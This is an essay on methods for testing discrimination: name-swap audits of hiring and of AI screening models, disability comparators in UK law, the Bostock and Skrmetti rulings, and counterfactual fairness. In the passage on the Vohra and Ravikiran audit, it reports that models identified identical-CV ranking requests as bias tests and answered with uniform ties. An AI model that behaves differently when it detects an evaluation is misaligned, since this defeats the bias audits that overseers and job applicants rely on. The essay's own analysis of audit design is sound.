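If firms simply preferred minority candidates, anonymity would hurt all of them, but if firms only made allowances for career breaks, it would hurt only the minority candidates who had them. French firms counted career breaks less heavily against minority candidates, which favours the second explanation, but this finding comes from firms that volunteered. They may have been more willing to make allowances than the firms that declined, so both explanations could be true.

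A smaller penalty for a poor CV doesn't always mean better treatment, though. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, a weaker CV lowered the callback rate by 2.3 percentage points for applicants with white names and by only 0.5 for applicants with Black names. But even the stronger CVs with Black names got fewer callbacks (6.7%) than the weaker CVs with white names (8.5%). Employers may have paid less attention to the rest of the CV once they saw a Black name. The 1.8-point difference between the two effects could also be due to chance, since its standard error is about 1.6 points.

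### Five language models and 40,726 requests

Testers can run a name-swap experiment on AI screening software without needing real job vacancies. In September 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran reported the results of 40,726 requests to five language models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. For the hiring part, they put 40 names on each of 12 CVs. The names covered white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, decided whether to shortlist them, or ranked four at a time.

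None of the audit's 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. The table shows the hiring results for Black and white names. The detection limit is the smallest true gap that the audit had an 80% chance of finding.

| Output | Estimated gap | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.047 points in favour of Black names | 0.064 points |
| Shortlisting | 0.2 percentage points in favour of white names | 0.5 percentage points |
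| Ranking, after 3,000 extra requests | 0.008 positions | 0.074 positions |

The audit would almost certainly have detected a shortlisting gap as large as the 3.2 points in Boston and Chicago. But it used only 12 CVs, and if a model clearly accepts or rejects most of them, a name may slightly affect the model's assessment without changing the decision. The ratings are consistent with this. Four of the five models rated CVs with Black names slightly higher, and the average difference was barely significant before correction.

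The audit was less sensitive to gaps in rankings for lending and medical triage than for hiring. In triage, it could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.23 positions or more. Vohra and Ravikiran tested their analysis by adding artificial gaps to the triage rankings. It estimated a gap of 0.50 positions as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but couldn't distinguish gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 from zero.

Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest group effect was 0.049 standard deviations, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish which effect is larger. If an employer lists applicants alphabetically, the advantage of being first could create a gap between groups whose surnames tend to start with different letters.

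When the audit's four applications were the same CV under four names, the models declared a tie every time. They did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties don't show that the models would treat groups equally when they have to choose. When asked what such a request was for, the models usually answered that it was a test of fairness or bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their conclusions about ranking on sets of CVs that differed in quality, with the names rotated among them. The models described only 2% of these sets as bias tests.

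A name-swap study can show a false effect if it puts Black and white names on CVs of different quality. In one check, one rewording of the instructions seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points relative to white applicants, but the researchers had mistakenly assigned the Black names to weaker CVs. When the names were compared on the same CVs, the rewording had an effect of 0.01 points.

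### Turning every applicant into a member of the privileged group

An employer may pass an audit of averages and still have to explain a particular rejection. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes a method for this, published in August. The auditor lists the protected attributes and their close proxies, sets them all to the values of the privileged group, and runs the application through the software again. The result is

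shift = original score − score with the privileged group's values.

If a woman's application scores 50 and the altered version scores 60, her shift is −10. The method flags her application if the change also turns a rejection into an acceptance.

Barach calls the change "neutralizing" the proxies, but it turns a woman's application into a man's rather than into one of unstated sex, so it swaps in one direction only. An applicant who already has all the privileged values always gets a shift of zero. At a firm like the French ones that volunteered, the method would therefore miss a majority applicant who lost out to a favoured minority applicant.

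Barach rejected the average applicant as the baseline, arguing that software that ignores protected attributes could still show a shift. That is mistaken, because such software gives the same score whatever value the auditor enters, so the shift is zero with either baseline. The privileged baseline is still a reasonable choice for an auditor who wants to know whether a woman would have been accepted if she were a man.

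Barach describes the method as a practical approximation to counterfactual fairness, which requires that a decision would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group. If an applicant had grown up as a man, she might have studied a different subject or worked longer hours. Working out which of these details would have changed requires a causal model. Barach's method does not use one and leaves the details as they are, so it shows only whether the software's use of the listed attributes changed the applicant's result.

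That could still help an applicant challenge a rejection. In one example, a rejected applicant scored 28.1, but would have scored 66.3 and been accepted with the privileged values. However, the example comes from US census data, in which earning more than $50,000 stood in for passing a hiring round. Barach trained the scoring software on these data, and its inputs included sex, race and whether the person was over 40. The other dataset concerned reoffending, so neither contained hiring decisions.

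In the census data, the software accepted women at 8% of the rate for men. Reversing every flagged decision raised this to 45%, below the 80% threshold that US regulators use as a rule of thumb. Barach attributes the remaining difference to education and working hours, which are correlated with sex but treated by the method as legitimate qualifications. An auditor who counted working hours as a proxy for sex would flag different applicants.

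Some of the results are hard to reconcile with the description of the method. If white men under 40 are the privileged baseline and the software favours them, switching to their values should help applicants or leave them unaffected. Yet the switch changed 8.0% of decisions, 0.9% from rejection to acceptance and 7.1% from acceptance to rejection. Perhaps the software favoured people over 40, who often earn more, although in Barach's example being over 40 lowered the score. Or perhaps the baseline in the experiment wasn't the one described.

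### A CV with no name

Vohra and Ravikiran added names to CVs that had none, so they could also have measured removal gaps by leaving some nameless. But an employer who receives one nameless CV among twenty may assume that the applicant was careless or has something to hide. If all twenty are nameless, the omission doesn't distinguish any of them.

This could have affected the French trial, because firms also received applications from outside the employment service, presumably with names. There is no sign that they avoided anonymous applicants in general, since the average number of interviews per vacancy didn't change. They may still have guessed anonymous applicants' identities from details such as a foreign degree or an Arabic language qualification.

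Anonymity can also affect who applies. In Helsinki, jobs advertised as anonymous attracted more applications and a larger share of women, but a smaller share of applicants with foreign-sounding names. A tester who deletes names from a fixed set of CVs can't detect this.

A tester could separate the effect of a missing name from the effect of standing out by asking a language model to rank the CVs once with every name removed and once with only one removed. If the nameless CV does worse only when the others have names, the model is reacting to the contrast. A third version could replace each name with a code such as "Applicant 4172", which fills the space without suggesting a sex or an ethnic group.

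Replacing every name with a supposedly neutral one still leaves clues about the applicant. "Alex Smith" leaves the applicant's sex open but suggests an English-speaking family, and "A. Smith" still has the surname. Names can also suggest age, social class or how foreign someone is, so changing one may alter more than the applicant's apparent race.

Using many names for each group makes the result less dependent on any one of them. When Vohra and Ravikiran left out each of their 40 names in turn, none of the main results changed by more than 0.02 standard deviations. But an average over 40 names still only covers CVs with names. A CV without a name could score higher or lower than all of those, just as the loan scorer that penalised any mention of sex gave its highest score when sex was left out.

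## Disability: choosing the comparison case

A name on a CV can suggest that an applicant is Black or a woman, but not that they are deaf. To test for disability bias, a tester has to write the disability into the application and then decide what the other version should say. The tester could compare a blind applicant's CV with one that doesn't mention disability, one that says the applicant has no disability, or one from a deaf applicant.

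| Versions compared | What a difference in scores could mean |
|---|---|
| Blind and not mentioned | The model responds to blindness, or to any mention of disability |
| Blind and "has no disability" | The model treats the two groups differently when both CVs raise the subject |
| "Has no disability" and not mentioned | The model reacts to the denial, or doesn't assume that unlabelled applicants are non-disabled |
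| Blind and deaf | The model treats the two disabilities differently, perhaps because one matters more for the job |

Explicit negation works better for disability than for race, because "has no disability" describes a single group. But the negation has to cover disability in general, because "not blind" is also true of a deaf applicant.

Applicants almost never write "I have no disability" on a CV, and most readers would wonder why someone had. The statement is ordinary only on a form where everyone answers a question about disability, and employers often collect that information separately from the CV.

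### "A person without a disability"

An older study shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. In *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) replaced "he" or "she" in 1,000 Reddit sentences with phrases such as "a blind person". They measured the change in score from a Google tool that rates how positive a text sounds, from −1 to +1. One of their phrases was "a person without a disability", so their averages allow a disability phrase to be compared with either the original pronoun or that phrase.

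| Phrase | Change from the pronoun | Change from "a person without a disability" |
|---|---|---|
| A person without a disability | −0.05 | 0 |
| A person with a disability | −0.05 | 0 |
| A blind person | −0.02 | +0.03 |
| A person with Down's syndrome | −0.14 | −0.09 |

"A blind person" makes a sentence score slightly more negative than the pronoun does, but slightly more positive than the explicit negation does. The negation lowers the score as much as "a person with a disability" does, so the cause may be the word "disability" or the awkwardness of replacing a pronoun with a five-word phrase. Only Down's syndrome has a clearly negative effect in both comparisons.

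Hutchinson and colleagues also ran short sentences through the toxicity filter Perspective. "I am a person" scored 0.08, "I am a tall person" 0.03 and "I am a deaf person" 0.44, so an extra adjective alone doesn't explain the increase. But such short sentences exaggerate the problem. Across the Reddit sentences, the recommended phrases for deaf people raised the score by an average of only 0.03.

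### Four extra lines on a CV

Applicants rarely declare a disability on a CV, but they may list an award or a society that reveals one. In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) tested how GPT-4 ranks such CVs. They started with the CV of one of the researchers, a disabled graduate student. For each disability they tested, they added four items that referred to it: a leadership award, a scholarship, a place on a diversity panel and membership of a student association. GPT-4 then ranked each longer CV against the original ten times for a research job at a software company.

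| Subject of the four added items | Longer CV ranked first, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Disability in general | 5 |
| Blindness | 5 |
| Depression | 2 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 |
| Deafness | 1 |
| Autism | 0 |
| No particular subject | 10 |
| Seattle | 7 |
| Athletics | 6 |

The longer CV ranked first in only 15 of the 60 disability trials, although it contained everything in the original plus four more achievements. A version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to avoid prejudice against disabled people ranked it first in 37 trials, but still ranked the depression CV first only twice.

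The added items change the applicant's apparent qualifications as well as revealing a disability, so the test measures

difference in ranking = value of the extra achievements + effect of the disability.

If the achievements can only help, the test understates the penalty for disability. But GPT-4 often described the longer CVs as focused on diversity work and therefore narrower, so it may also have marked the applicant down for apparent activism. The Seattle and athletics items help to check this, because they also give the CV a theme. The autism CV did far worse than either. The blindness CV came first 5 times out of 10, about as often as the athletics CV. That looks like a penalty compared with the CV whose added items had no subject, but not compared with the athletics CV. The comparison is rough, because the later trials used an updated GPT-4 and included some ties, while the disability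 trials had none.

Glazko and colleagues left the whole award off their control CV instead of deleting only the word "disability" from its name, because an award open to all students could seem more prestigious than one open only to disabled students. They also point out that a real applicant who renamed an award could be committing fraud, while disabled applicants are often advised to leave such items off. The control CV therefore reflects a choice that real applicants face, but it doesn't isolate the effect of disability because it also has one less award.

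### Tests that use disclosure forms

Later studies changed the comparison as well as the models, so they can't show whether newer models would rank Glazko and colleagues' CVs differently.

*The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (Kamruzzaman and Kim, 2025) uses the three answers that large employers offer on their disability forms: yes, no and "I do not want to answer". Five small models had to choose one of three candidates who differed only in that answer. All five most often chose the candidate who answered "no". Between the other two, Llama 3.2 and Mistral preferred the candidate who declined to answer over the one with a disability, while GPT-4o-mini had the opposite preference.

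Declining to answer isn't the same as removing the attribute, because the model's input still shows that the candidate had a chance to answer and didn't. The forced choice also hides how strong the preference is, since a model that rates one candidate only slightly above two others may still choose that candidate every time.

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) give a better idea of the size of the effect. They had 29 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, choose between pairs of candidates with different qualifications for 177 occupations. Each CV included a block showing whether the candidate reported a disability. On average, the 20 models trained to follow instructions chose disabled candidates 6% less often than otherwise identical non-disabled ones, or about 48 choices for every 52. The same models favoured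 women by 13% and Black candidates by 8%. Some models, however, favoured disabled candidates.

Every CV mentioned disability, so the 6% gap is between CVs that state a disability and CVs that explicitly deny one. The phrase "reports no disability" may account for part of it. This also complicates Wang and colleagues' comparison with human employers, who gave disabled applicants 41% fewer positive responses in earlier field experiments, because ordinary applications in those experiments probably did not state that the applicant had no disability.

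### An employee off sick for months

British judges have disagreed about the comparison case too. The Disability Discrimination Act 1995 required employers to justify treating a disabled person, for a reason related to the disability, less favourably than "others to whom that reason does not or would not apply".

*Clark v TDG Ltd (t/a Novacold)* (1999) concerned Darren Clark, who did heavy manual work for Novacold. He stopped work in September 1996 after an injury, and his doctors couldn't say when he would be able to return. Novacold dismissed him the following January. The tribunal first compared him with someone who had been absent just as long for a reason other than disability. It thought Novacold would have dismissed that person as well, so Clark lost. The Court of Appeal instead compared him with someone to whom the reason for dismissal didn't apply, that is, someone able to do the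 job.

| Person | Disabled | Long absence | Employer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Yes | Yes | Dismiss |
| Comparator with the same absence | No | Yes | Dismiss |
| Comparator without the absence | No | No | Keep |

Given the tribunal's findings, the choice of comparison case decided the outcome. Novacold had accepted that keeping Clark on without sick pay would have cost it nothing, and the tribunal said that if the company had treated Clark less favourably, it could not have justified doing so.

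In 2008 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, returned to the narrower comparison in *Lewisham v Malcolm*. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (McKeown, 2009) recounts the history of Courtney Malcolm, a council tenant with schizophrenia who had unlawfully sublet his flat. The judges compared him with a tenant who had done the same but had no disability. XpertHR's *Mayor and Burgesses of the London Borough of Lewisham v Malcolm* notes that the vote was four to one. Baroness Hale dissented, arguing that the *Novacold* test reflected Parliament's intention and had caused no difficulties in practice. Later that year, an appeal tribunal extended the *Malcolm* comparator to employment, according to Hungerford-Welch (2009) in *Child Support Agency (Dudley) v Truman*.

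Each comparator has a weakness. Under *Malcolm*, an employer who dismisses everyone after six months' absence passes the test, even if most people absent that long are disabled. Under *Novacold*, almost any employee dismissed for absence has been treated worse than a colleague who was at work, so the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the employer can justify the dismissal.

Software testers face the same choice when they edit a personnel file. They make a *Malcolm* comparison if they change "disabled" to "not disabled" but keep the absence, and a *Novacold* comparison if they delete the absence too. Software that penalises absence but ignores the disability label will pass the *Malcolm* test and fail the *Novacold* test.

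### Section 15: no comparator

The UK Parliament settled the dispute over comparators for disability by dropping the comparator. The earlier law used the words "less favourably", which called for a comparison with someone else. Under section 15 of the Equality Act 2010, an employer discriminates by treating a disabled person "unfavourably because of something arising in consequence of" the disability, unless the treatment is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

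Serjeants' Inn's *Discrimination arising from disability* (2017), a barristers' guide, describes two causal links the employee must establish. If an employee is dismissed after being absent, the disability must have led to the absence, and the absence to the dismissal. The employer can then argue that it didn't know about the disability and couldn't reasonably have been expected to, or that the dismissal was justified. The employer's treatment of other absent employees may bear on the justification, but the employee doesn't need to find one who kept their job.

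The *Equality Act 2010 Explanatory Notes* give the example of a pub licensee who mistakes a customer's slurred speech, caused by cerebral palsy, for drunkenness and refuses to serve him. The licensee would presumably turn away anyone else who sounded drunk, so the customer would have no claim under *Malcolm*. Under section 15, he has a claim if a reasonable person would have realised that he was disabled, unless the licensee can justify the refusal.

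Suppose recruitment software gives a low score to an applicant with multiple sclerosis and a two-year career break. A paired test can help show whether the break lowered the score. The tester should keep the illness in the file and delete the break. If the score rises, the break was lowering it. The test can't show whether the illness caused the break, which depends on the applicant's medical and work history, or whether the employer has a good reason to penalise breaks, which depends on the job. Swapping the illness for "no disability" while keeping the break could miss the problem, because the score might not change.

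Section 15 doesn't apply in Northern Ireland. The Equality Commission for Northern Ireland's *Malcolm case summary legal briefing* explains that the 2010 Act, which undid the effects of *Malcolm* in Great Britain, doesn't extend there.

### When the same treatment is the failure

Employers may also have to treat a disabled person differently. The 1995 Act required them to make reasonable adjustments when their working arrangements or premises put a disabled person at a substantial disadvantage. In Clark's case, the appeal tribunal suggested that Novacold might have changed his hours, given some of his duties to others or provided supervision. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's *Disability discrimination* lists failure to make reasonable adjustments as a separate type of discrimination under the current law.

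A recruitment chatbot that invites every applicant to a telephone interview gives the same output whether or not the applicant is deaf. It would pass removal, explicit negation and swap tests, but many deaf applicants could not take part in the interview. To catch this, a tester has to separate the assessment of the applicant from the interview arrangements. The table shows what a good system might return for four otherwise identical applications.

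| Application | Rating | Interview |
|---|---|---|
| Disability not mentioned | 7 out of 10 | Telephone, with an offer of adjustments |
| "Has no disability" | 7 out of 10 | Telephone |
| Deaf, asks for written questions | 7 out of 10 | Written questions |
| Blind, uses a screen reader | 7 out of 10 | Telephone, with documents the screen reader can read |

Equal ratings are the right target here only if the disability doesn't affect how well the person could do the job once the adjustments are in place.

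A model's rating of a candidate and its offer of adjustments can affect each other. In one of Kamruzzaman and Kim's examples, Mistral chose the candidate without a disability partly because he had apparently built a career "without needing accommodations". Employers may reason the same way. Wang and colleagues cite research finding that the Americans with Disabilities Act failed to improve disabled people's employment or even reduced it, partly because employers expected adjustments to be expensive. A tester who checks only whether a model offers adjustments could therefore miss that it also gives the candidate a lower rating.

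Some measures of bias also make it hard for a model to mention disability without being scored as biased. In *ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues, 2025), six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7, wrote conversations between two managers about a job candidate. At least one harmful remark appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates and in 43.3% of those about a candidate with no stated identity. Part of that gap follows from the definitions, because several of the categories of harm can hardly apply to a candidate without a disability. One covers unrequested offers of help, such as a proposal to provide assistive technology and an assistant.

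Offering an adjustment before an applicant asks can be patronising, but an employer who waits for every applicant to ask may fail to make an adjustment that the law requires. The study's comparisons between disabilities avoid some of this difficulty, because every candidate in them has a disability. The models exaggerated the talents of autistic candidates more than those of blind candidates or candidates with cerebral palsy, and one manager speculated that an autistic developer might write "bug-free code", which is a stereotype whether or not the candidate needs an adjustment.

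## The Bostock ruling and whether sex or race can be changed alone

When British judges asked how an employer would have treated someone who wasn't disabled, they disagreed about whether to imagine that person with the same long absence as the disabled employee. American judges have disagreed in a similar way about sex. Some facts about a person, such as being gay, depend partly on the person's sex, so a judge who imagines changing the sex has to decide whether those facts change too.

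In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court decided the cases of three fired employees together. Clayton County, Georgia, fired Gerald Bostock, a child welfare advocate, soon after he joined a gay softball league. A skydiving company fired Donald Zarda, an instructor, days after he mentioned that he was gay. A funeral home fired Aimee Stephens after she said that she planned to live and work as a woman. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from firing someone "because of" sex, but it doesn't mention sexual orientation or gender identity. The court ruled 6–3 for the employees. The majority assumed for the sake of argument that "sex" meant biological sex, as the dissenters insisted.

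### Two ways to make Gerald Bostock a woman

Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, took "because of" to mean that the employer would have decided differently if the employee's sex had been different. The test is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Sex needn't be the only cause, or even the main one, just as a collision can happen both because one driver ran a red light and because the other failed to signal a turn.

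Gorsuch imagined a man and a woman who are both attracted to men and whom the employer considers otherwise identical. If the employer fires the man for being attracted to men and keeps the woman, he has lost his job for a trait the employer tolerates in her. This is a swap, with a woman attracted to men as the comparator.

The employers objected that the swap changes orientation as well as sex, because a woman attracted to men is heterosexual. They wanted to compare Bostock with a woman attracted to women, whom the county would also have fired. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, agreed that Gorsuch's two employees differed in both sex and orientation. He added two more people to the example and pointed out that the two who lose their jobs have only their attraction to their own sex in common.

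| Employee | Employer's decision | Sex changed, attraction kept | Sex changed, orientation kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man attracted to men | Fire | Woman attracted to men: keep | Woman attracted to women: fire |
| Woman attracted to men | Keep | Man attracted to men: fire | Man attracted to women: keep |
| Woman attracted to women | Fire | Man attracted to women: keep | Man attracted to men: fire |
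| Man attracted to women | Keep | Woman attracted to women: fire | Woman attracted to men: keep |

Neither method changes only one thing. Let *s* be the employee's sex and *t* the sex the employee is attracted to, with +1 for male and −1 for female. Leaving bisexual people aside, the employee's orientation is

*o* = *s* × *t*,

which is +1 for gay men and lesbians and −1 for straight people. If *s* changes, either *t* or *o* has to change too. The instruction to change one thing at a time doesn't settle which.

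If a tester pairs the four employees by whom they are attracted to, the decision flips in both pairs, once against the man and once against the woman, so the flip rate is 100% but the swap gap is zero. If the tester pairs them by orientation, the decision flips in neither pair. The employers argued that treating gay men and lesbians equally badly was a defence. Gorsuch replied that Title VII protects individuals, so every flip counts. An employer who fires Hannah for not being feminine enough and Bob for not being masculine enough has broken the law twice.

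That reply explains why a zero gap is no defence, but it doesn't justify pairing employees by attraction. Gorsuch justifies the pairing better with the example of an employer who hires only men as mechanics and only women as secretaries. When a woman applies to be a mechanic, changing her sex also changes whether she fits the employer's idea of who should do the job. If the court had to keep that mismatch constant, it would compare her with a man who applied to be a secretary. The employer would reject him too, so the court would have to find no discrimination, a result nobody accepts.

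This example has the same algebra as Bostock's case, with the job in place of *t*, so a general rule of keeping the sex-relative trait fixed would permit some obvious discrimination. Alito needs a reason to treat orientation differently from unsuitability for a "man's job". His reason is that Title VII lists five forbidden grounds and leaves employers free to use any other, even a dislike of Scorpios. A swap can't establish whether that is the best reading of the statute.

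A tester who edits personnel files can make either comparison without noticing. If a file says "male, husband named David", changing "male" to "female" makes it describe a woman with a husband. If it says "male, homosexual", the same edit makes it describe a lesbian. Software that rejects all gay or lesbian applicants would fail the test on the first file and pass it on the second.

### Rejecting applicants without knowing their sex

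Alito also made a removal argument. An employer could refuse to hire gay people without ever learning whether an applicant was a man or a woman. The US military did something like this for years, using an enlistment form that asked applicants whether they were homosexual. Alito reasoned that an employer who doesn't know an applicant's sex can't reject the applicant because of it. The employees' lawyer had conceded at the hearing that such a blind policy wouldn't be sex discrimination.

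Gorsuch answered with the example of a job application form that has a single box for applicants who are "either black or Catholic". An employer who rejects everyone who ticks the box violates Title VII, even without learning any particular applicant's race or religion. Gorsuch added that nobody could write instructions for a "homosexual" box without using a word such as "man", "woman" or "sex".

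The example shows that ignorance of the attribute isn't a defence. The applicant uses the attribute to decide whether to tick the box, and the employer then acts on the answer. Blinding fails here for the same reason it fails when a file contains a proxy. But Alito fairly replied that race and religion are both on Title VII's list, so everyone who ticks the "black or Catholic" box does so for a protected reason. The judges disagreed about whether the same is true of the "homosexual" box.

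A box for applicants married to someone of a different race would have been a closer parallel. Ticking it wouldn't reveal an applicant's race, just as ticking "homosexual" wouldn't reveal their sex, and the employer could reject everyone who ticked it, Black or white. Lower courts have treated penalties for interracial relationships as race discrimination, and Alito agreed. He argued from history that bans on "race-mixing" helped keep Black people in an inferior position, whereas hostility to gay people had no comparable aim of subordinating men or women. That may be a real difference, but if history decides the matter, a rule can still discriminate even when an employer could apply it without knowing anyone's race or sex. The employer with separate jobs for men and women could also apply its rule without knowing anyone's sex, by adding a box for applicants seeking a job unusual for their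 sex.

The result of removing sex also depends on what remains in the file. Gorsuch described an office party where an employee introduces their wife, Susan, to a manager. An employer who fires gay people can't apply the policy to that employee without knowing the employee's sex. Alito replied that the employer already knew the employee was a woman and learned only her orientation at the party. Both descriptions are accurate. Deleting the employee's sex changes nothing if the file records "homosexual", but if it records "wife named Susan", a reader or language model has to guess the employee's orientation.

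The "black or Catholic" form also shows a weakness in changing one attribute at a time. An applicant who is both Black and Catholic would still tick the box if only their race or only their religion changed, so neither is a but-for cause of the rejection, meaning one without which it wouldn't have happened. A tester would have to change both to detect the problem. A 1991 amendment lets employees win under Title VII if a protected attribute was a "motivating factor", which would presumably cover this applicant.

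### Drugs, diagnoses and a minor's sex

In *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court justices disagreed about what else changes when a patient's sex is hypothetically changed. The case concerned a Tennessee law that bars doctors from giving minors puberty blockers or hormones to help them live as a gender that differs from their biological sex, or to relieve distress about the difference. Doctors may still give minors the same drugs for other conditions, such as unusually early puberty.

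If the law classified patients by sex, Tennessee would have to show that the classification was substantially related to an important objective. Otherwise the law needed only a conceivable rational basis. The court ruled six to three that the law classified by age and medical use, not sex, and upheld it.

Chief Justice John Roberts argued that a medical treatment consists of a drug and the condition it is for. He considered a transgender boy, a minor whose biological sex is female and who identifies as male. The boy wants testosterone for gender dysphoria, the distress that such a mismatch can cause, and the law forbids it. Roberts wrote that if the boy's biological sex were male, he still couldn't have testosterone, because he would have no diagnosis that permits it. With a permitted diagnosis, he could have it whatever his sex.

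Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, kept the drug's purpose fixed instead of the diagnostic rules. In her example, a teenager is distressed by new facial hair that looks too masculine. A doctor may prescribe drugs to suppress it if the patient is female but not if the patient is male. Roberts objected that changing the patient's sex in the example doesn't automatically turn a girl's diagnosis of hirsutism, or male-pattern hair growth, into gender dysphoria.

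| Patient with unwanted facial hair | Diagnosis | Hormones or puberty blockers |
|---|---|---|
| Girl | Hirsutism | Allowed |
| Boy | Gender dysphoria | Forbidden |
| Boy | Early puberty | Allowed |

In Bostock's case, by contrast, Roberts thought that changing the gay man's sex would automatically change his sexual orientation, since a woman attracted to men is straight. Sotomayor accepted that changing sex may also change the diagnosis, but argued that sex and diagnosis can both be causes, as sex and attraction were in *Bostock*.

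Roberts is right that facial hair doesn't determine the boy's diagnosis, so changing "girl" to "boy" leaves the new case incomplete and weakens Sotomayor's example as a swap. Her stronger evidence is the wording of the law, which lets doctors treat a physical abnormality that is "inconsistent with the normal development of a human being of the minor's sex". Whether facial hair counts as an abnormality depends on the patient's sex, so the permitted diagnosis already contains information about sex, much as the "homosexual" box does. A pharmacist could apply the law to a prescription marked "gender dysphoria" without knowing the patient's sex, but would need to know it for one marked "to reduce facial hair".

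Roberts agreed that abstract wording can't hide a classification. A ban on marrying "an individual of a different race" would still classify by race, because it would stop a Black woman from marrying a white man whom a white woman could marry. He thought medicine was different, since a drug can be suitable for one condition and not another. Tennessee had concluded that these drugs carried greater risks when used for gender dysphoria. Sotomayor answered that biological differences can justify a classification by sex, but a court should examine the justification before accepting it. A commentator on The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, agreed with the outcome but found her argument under *Bostock* more persuasive than expected.

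The U.S. Supreme Court left open whether *Bostock*'s reasoning applies outside Title VII. A year later, in *West Virginia v. B. P. J.* (2026), it upheld laws in West Virginia and Idaho that keep students whose biological sex is male, including transgender girls, off girls' sports teams. The effect of changing sex wasn't in doubt in this case, since the court accepted that the laws classify by sex. It upheld them because the classification was substantially related to safety and fair competition.

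The West Virginia student had also relied on Title IX, which bars sex discrimination in federally funded education. The court held that Title IX allows separate teams and that *Bostock* was "not relevant" to sports. Gorsuch went further and argued that *Bostock* supported the result, according to the law firm RumbergerKirk's summary, *Supreme Court Rules Schools May Limit Girls’ Sports Teams to Biological Females*. *Bostock* had taken "sex" to be biological, and Title IX expressly anticipates single-sex teams.

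Education Week (2026) reports that the three liberal justices also rejected the *Bostock* argument under Title IX. They disagreed with the majority about the Constitution, and Sotomayor would have sent the West Virginia case back for more fact-finding, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows state laws regulating transgender athletes*. The employment lawyers Scheck and Raines (2026) note in *Employment Implications of the Supreme Court's Decision Impacting Transgender Athletes* that *Bostock* still protects transgender employees.

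A rule can therefore fail a swap test and still be lawful. The swap shows that sex affects the outcome, and a court may then have to decide whether the reason for the rule is good enough.

### The driver of the red car

In computer science, *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a decision as fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Its general rule for this comparison is to keep fixed everything the protected attribute doesn't cause and allow the rest to change.

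With *A* for the attribute, *X* for the person's other recorded details and *Ŷ* for the decision, the definition is

P(*Ŷ*ₐ = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ*ₐ′ = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

for every decision *y* and every other possible value *a*′ of the attribute. *Ŷ*ₐ′ is the decision the person would have received if the attribute had been *a*′. Both sides describe the same person, whose actual details are *x* and *a*, so the definition doesn't compare two people who happen to have similar files.

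The calculation needs a causal model, a set of equations describing how each detail depends on the others and on unrecorded background factors. The analyst uses the person's actual details to infer the background factors, sets the attribute to its new value, and recalculates everything that depends on it.

One of Kusner and colleagues' examples is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars. People of one race prefer red cars too, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. Some invented numbers show what happens if the insurer uses the preference for red to set prices. Let

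red score = aggressiveness + 1 for members of group B.

A driver from group B with an aggressiveness of 2 has a red score of 3. One insurer charges $100 per point of red score. Another subtracts 1 from the score of everyone in group B before it charges them.

| Pricing rule | Actual price | Price if only the race entry changes | Price if race changes in the causal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 × red score | $300 | $300 | $200 |
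| $100 × (red score − 1 for group B) | $200 | $300 | $200 |

The rule that ignores race passes when a tester edits the race entry, but it isn't counterfactually fair, because the same driver would have had a lower red score and a lower price in the other group. The rule that uses race is counterfactually fair but fails the same edit. Kusner and colleagues call leaving the attribute out "fairness through unawareness", and use the example to show that it can introduce unfairness where there was none.

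The corrected price may conflict with American law. Gorsuch relied on a 1978 case, *Manhart*, in which an employer made women pay more into a pension fund because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court held that this was sex discrimination, even though the employer was trying to equalise the cost between the sexes. An employer that adjusted applicants' scores by race to correct for a misleading proxy could face a similar objection.

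The original definition of counterfactual fairness holds constant only the attributes that don't depend on race, but later writers sometimes describe it as if it were the one-word edit. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a loan application that should get the same decision if the applicant's race or gender were different and "all other attributes remain constant". On that reading, the insurer that ignores race would be fair.

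The original definition can be demanding. Kusner and colleagues describe borrowers who are more likely to default because prejudiced employers won't hire them. If race affects default this way, a bank that predicted every default correctly would still fail to meet the definition, since some of its customers would have had jobs and repaid their loans if their race had been different. A bank might reply that it didn't cause the unemployment and can't lend as if it hadn't happened. Kusner and colleagues mention variants of the definition that allow a decision to use some effects of the attribute, but someone has to choose which effects to allow.

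### When the causal model decides the answer

Whether the county's policy in Bostock's case is counterfactually fair depends on the model. If one analyst treats an employee's sex and the sex the employee is attracted to as the basic facts, and calculates orientation from them, changing Bostock's sex makes him a straight woman. The county keeps her, so the policy is unfair. If another analyst treats sex and orientation as basic and calculates attraction from them, changing his sex makes him a lesbian. The county still fires her, so the policy is fair.

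A complete record of everyone the county ever fired wouldn't show which model to use, because both fit it equally well. Silva, who helped write the original definition, notes more generally in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that causal models can predict the same results for all observations and experiments but differ on which decision rules are counterfactually fair. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) likewise argues that anyone applying the definition first has to choose which imagined worlds to consider and what makes one close to the actual world.

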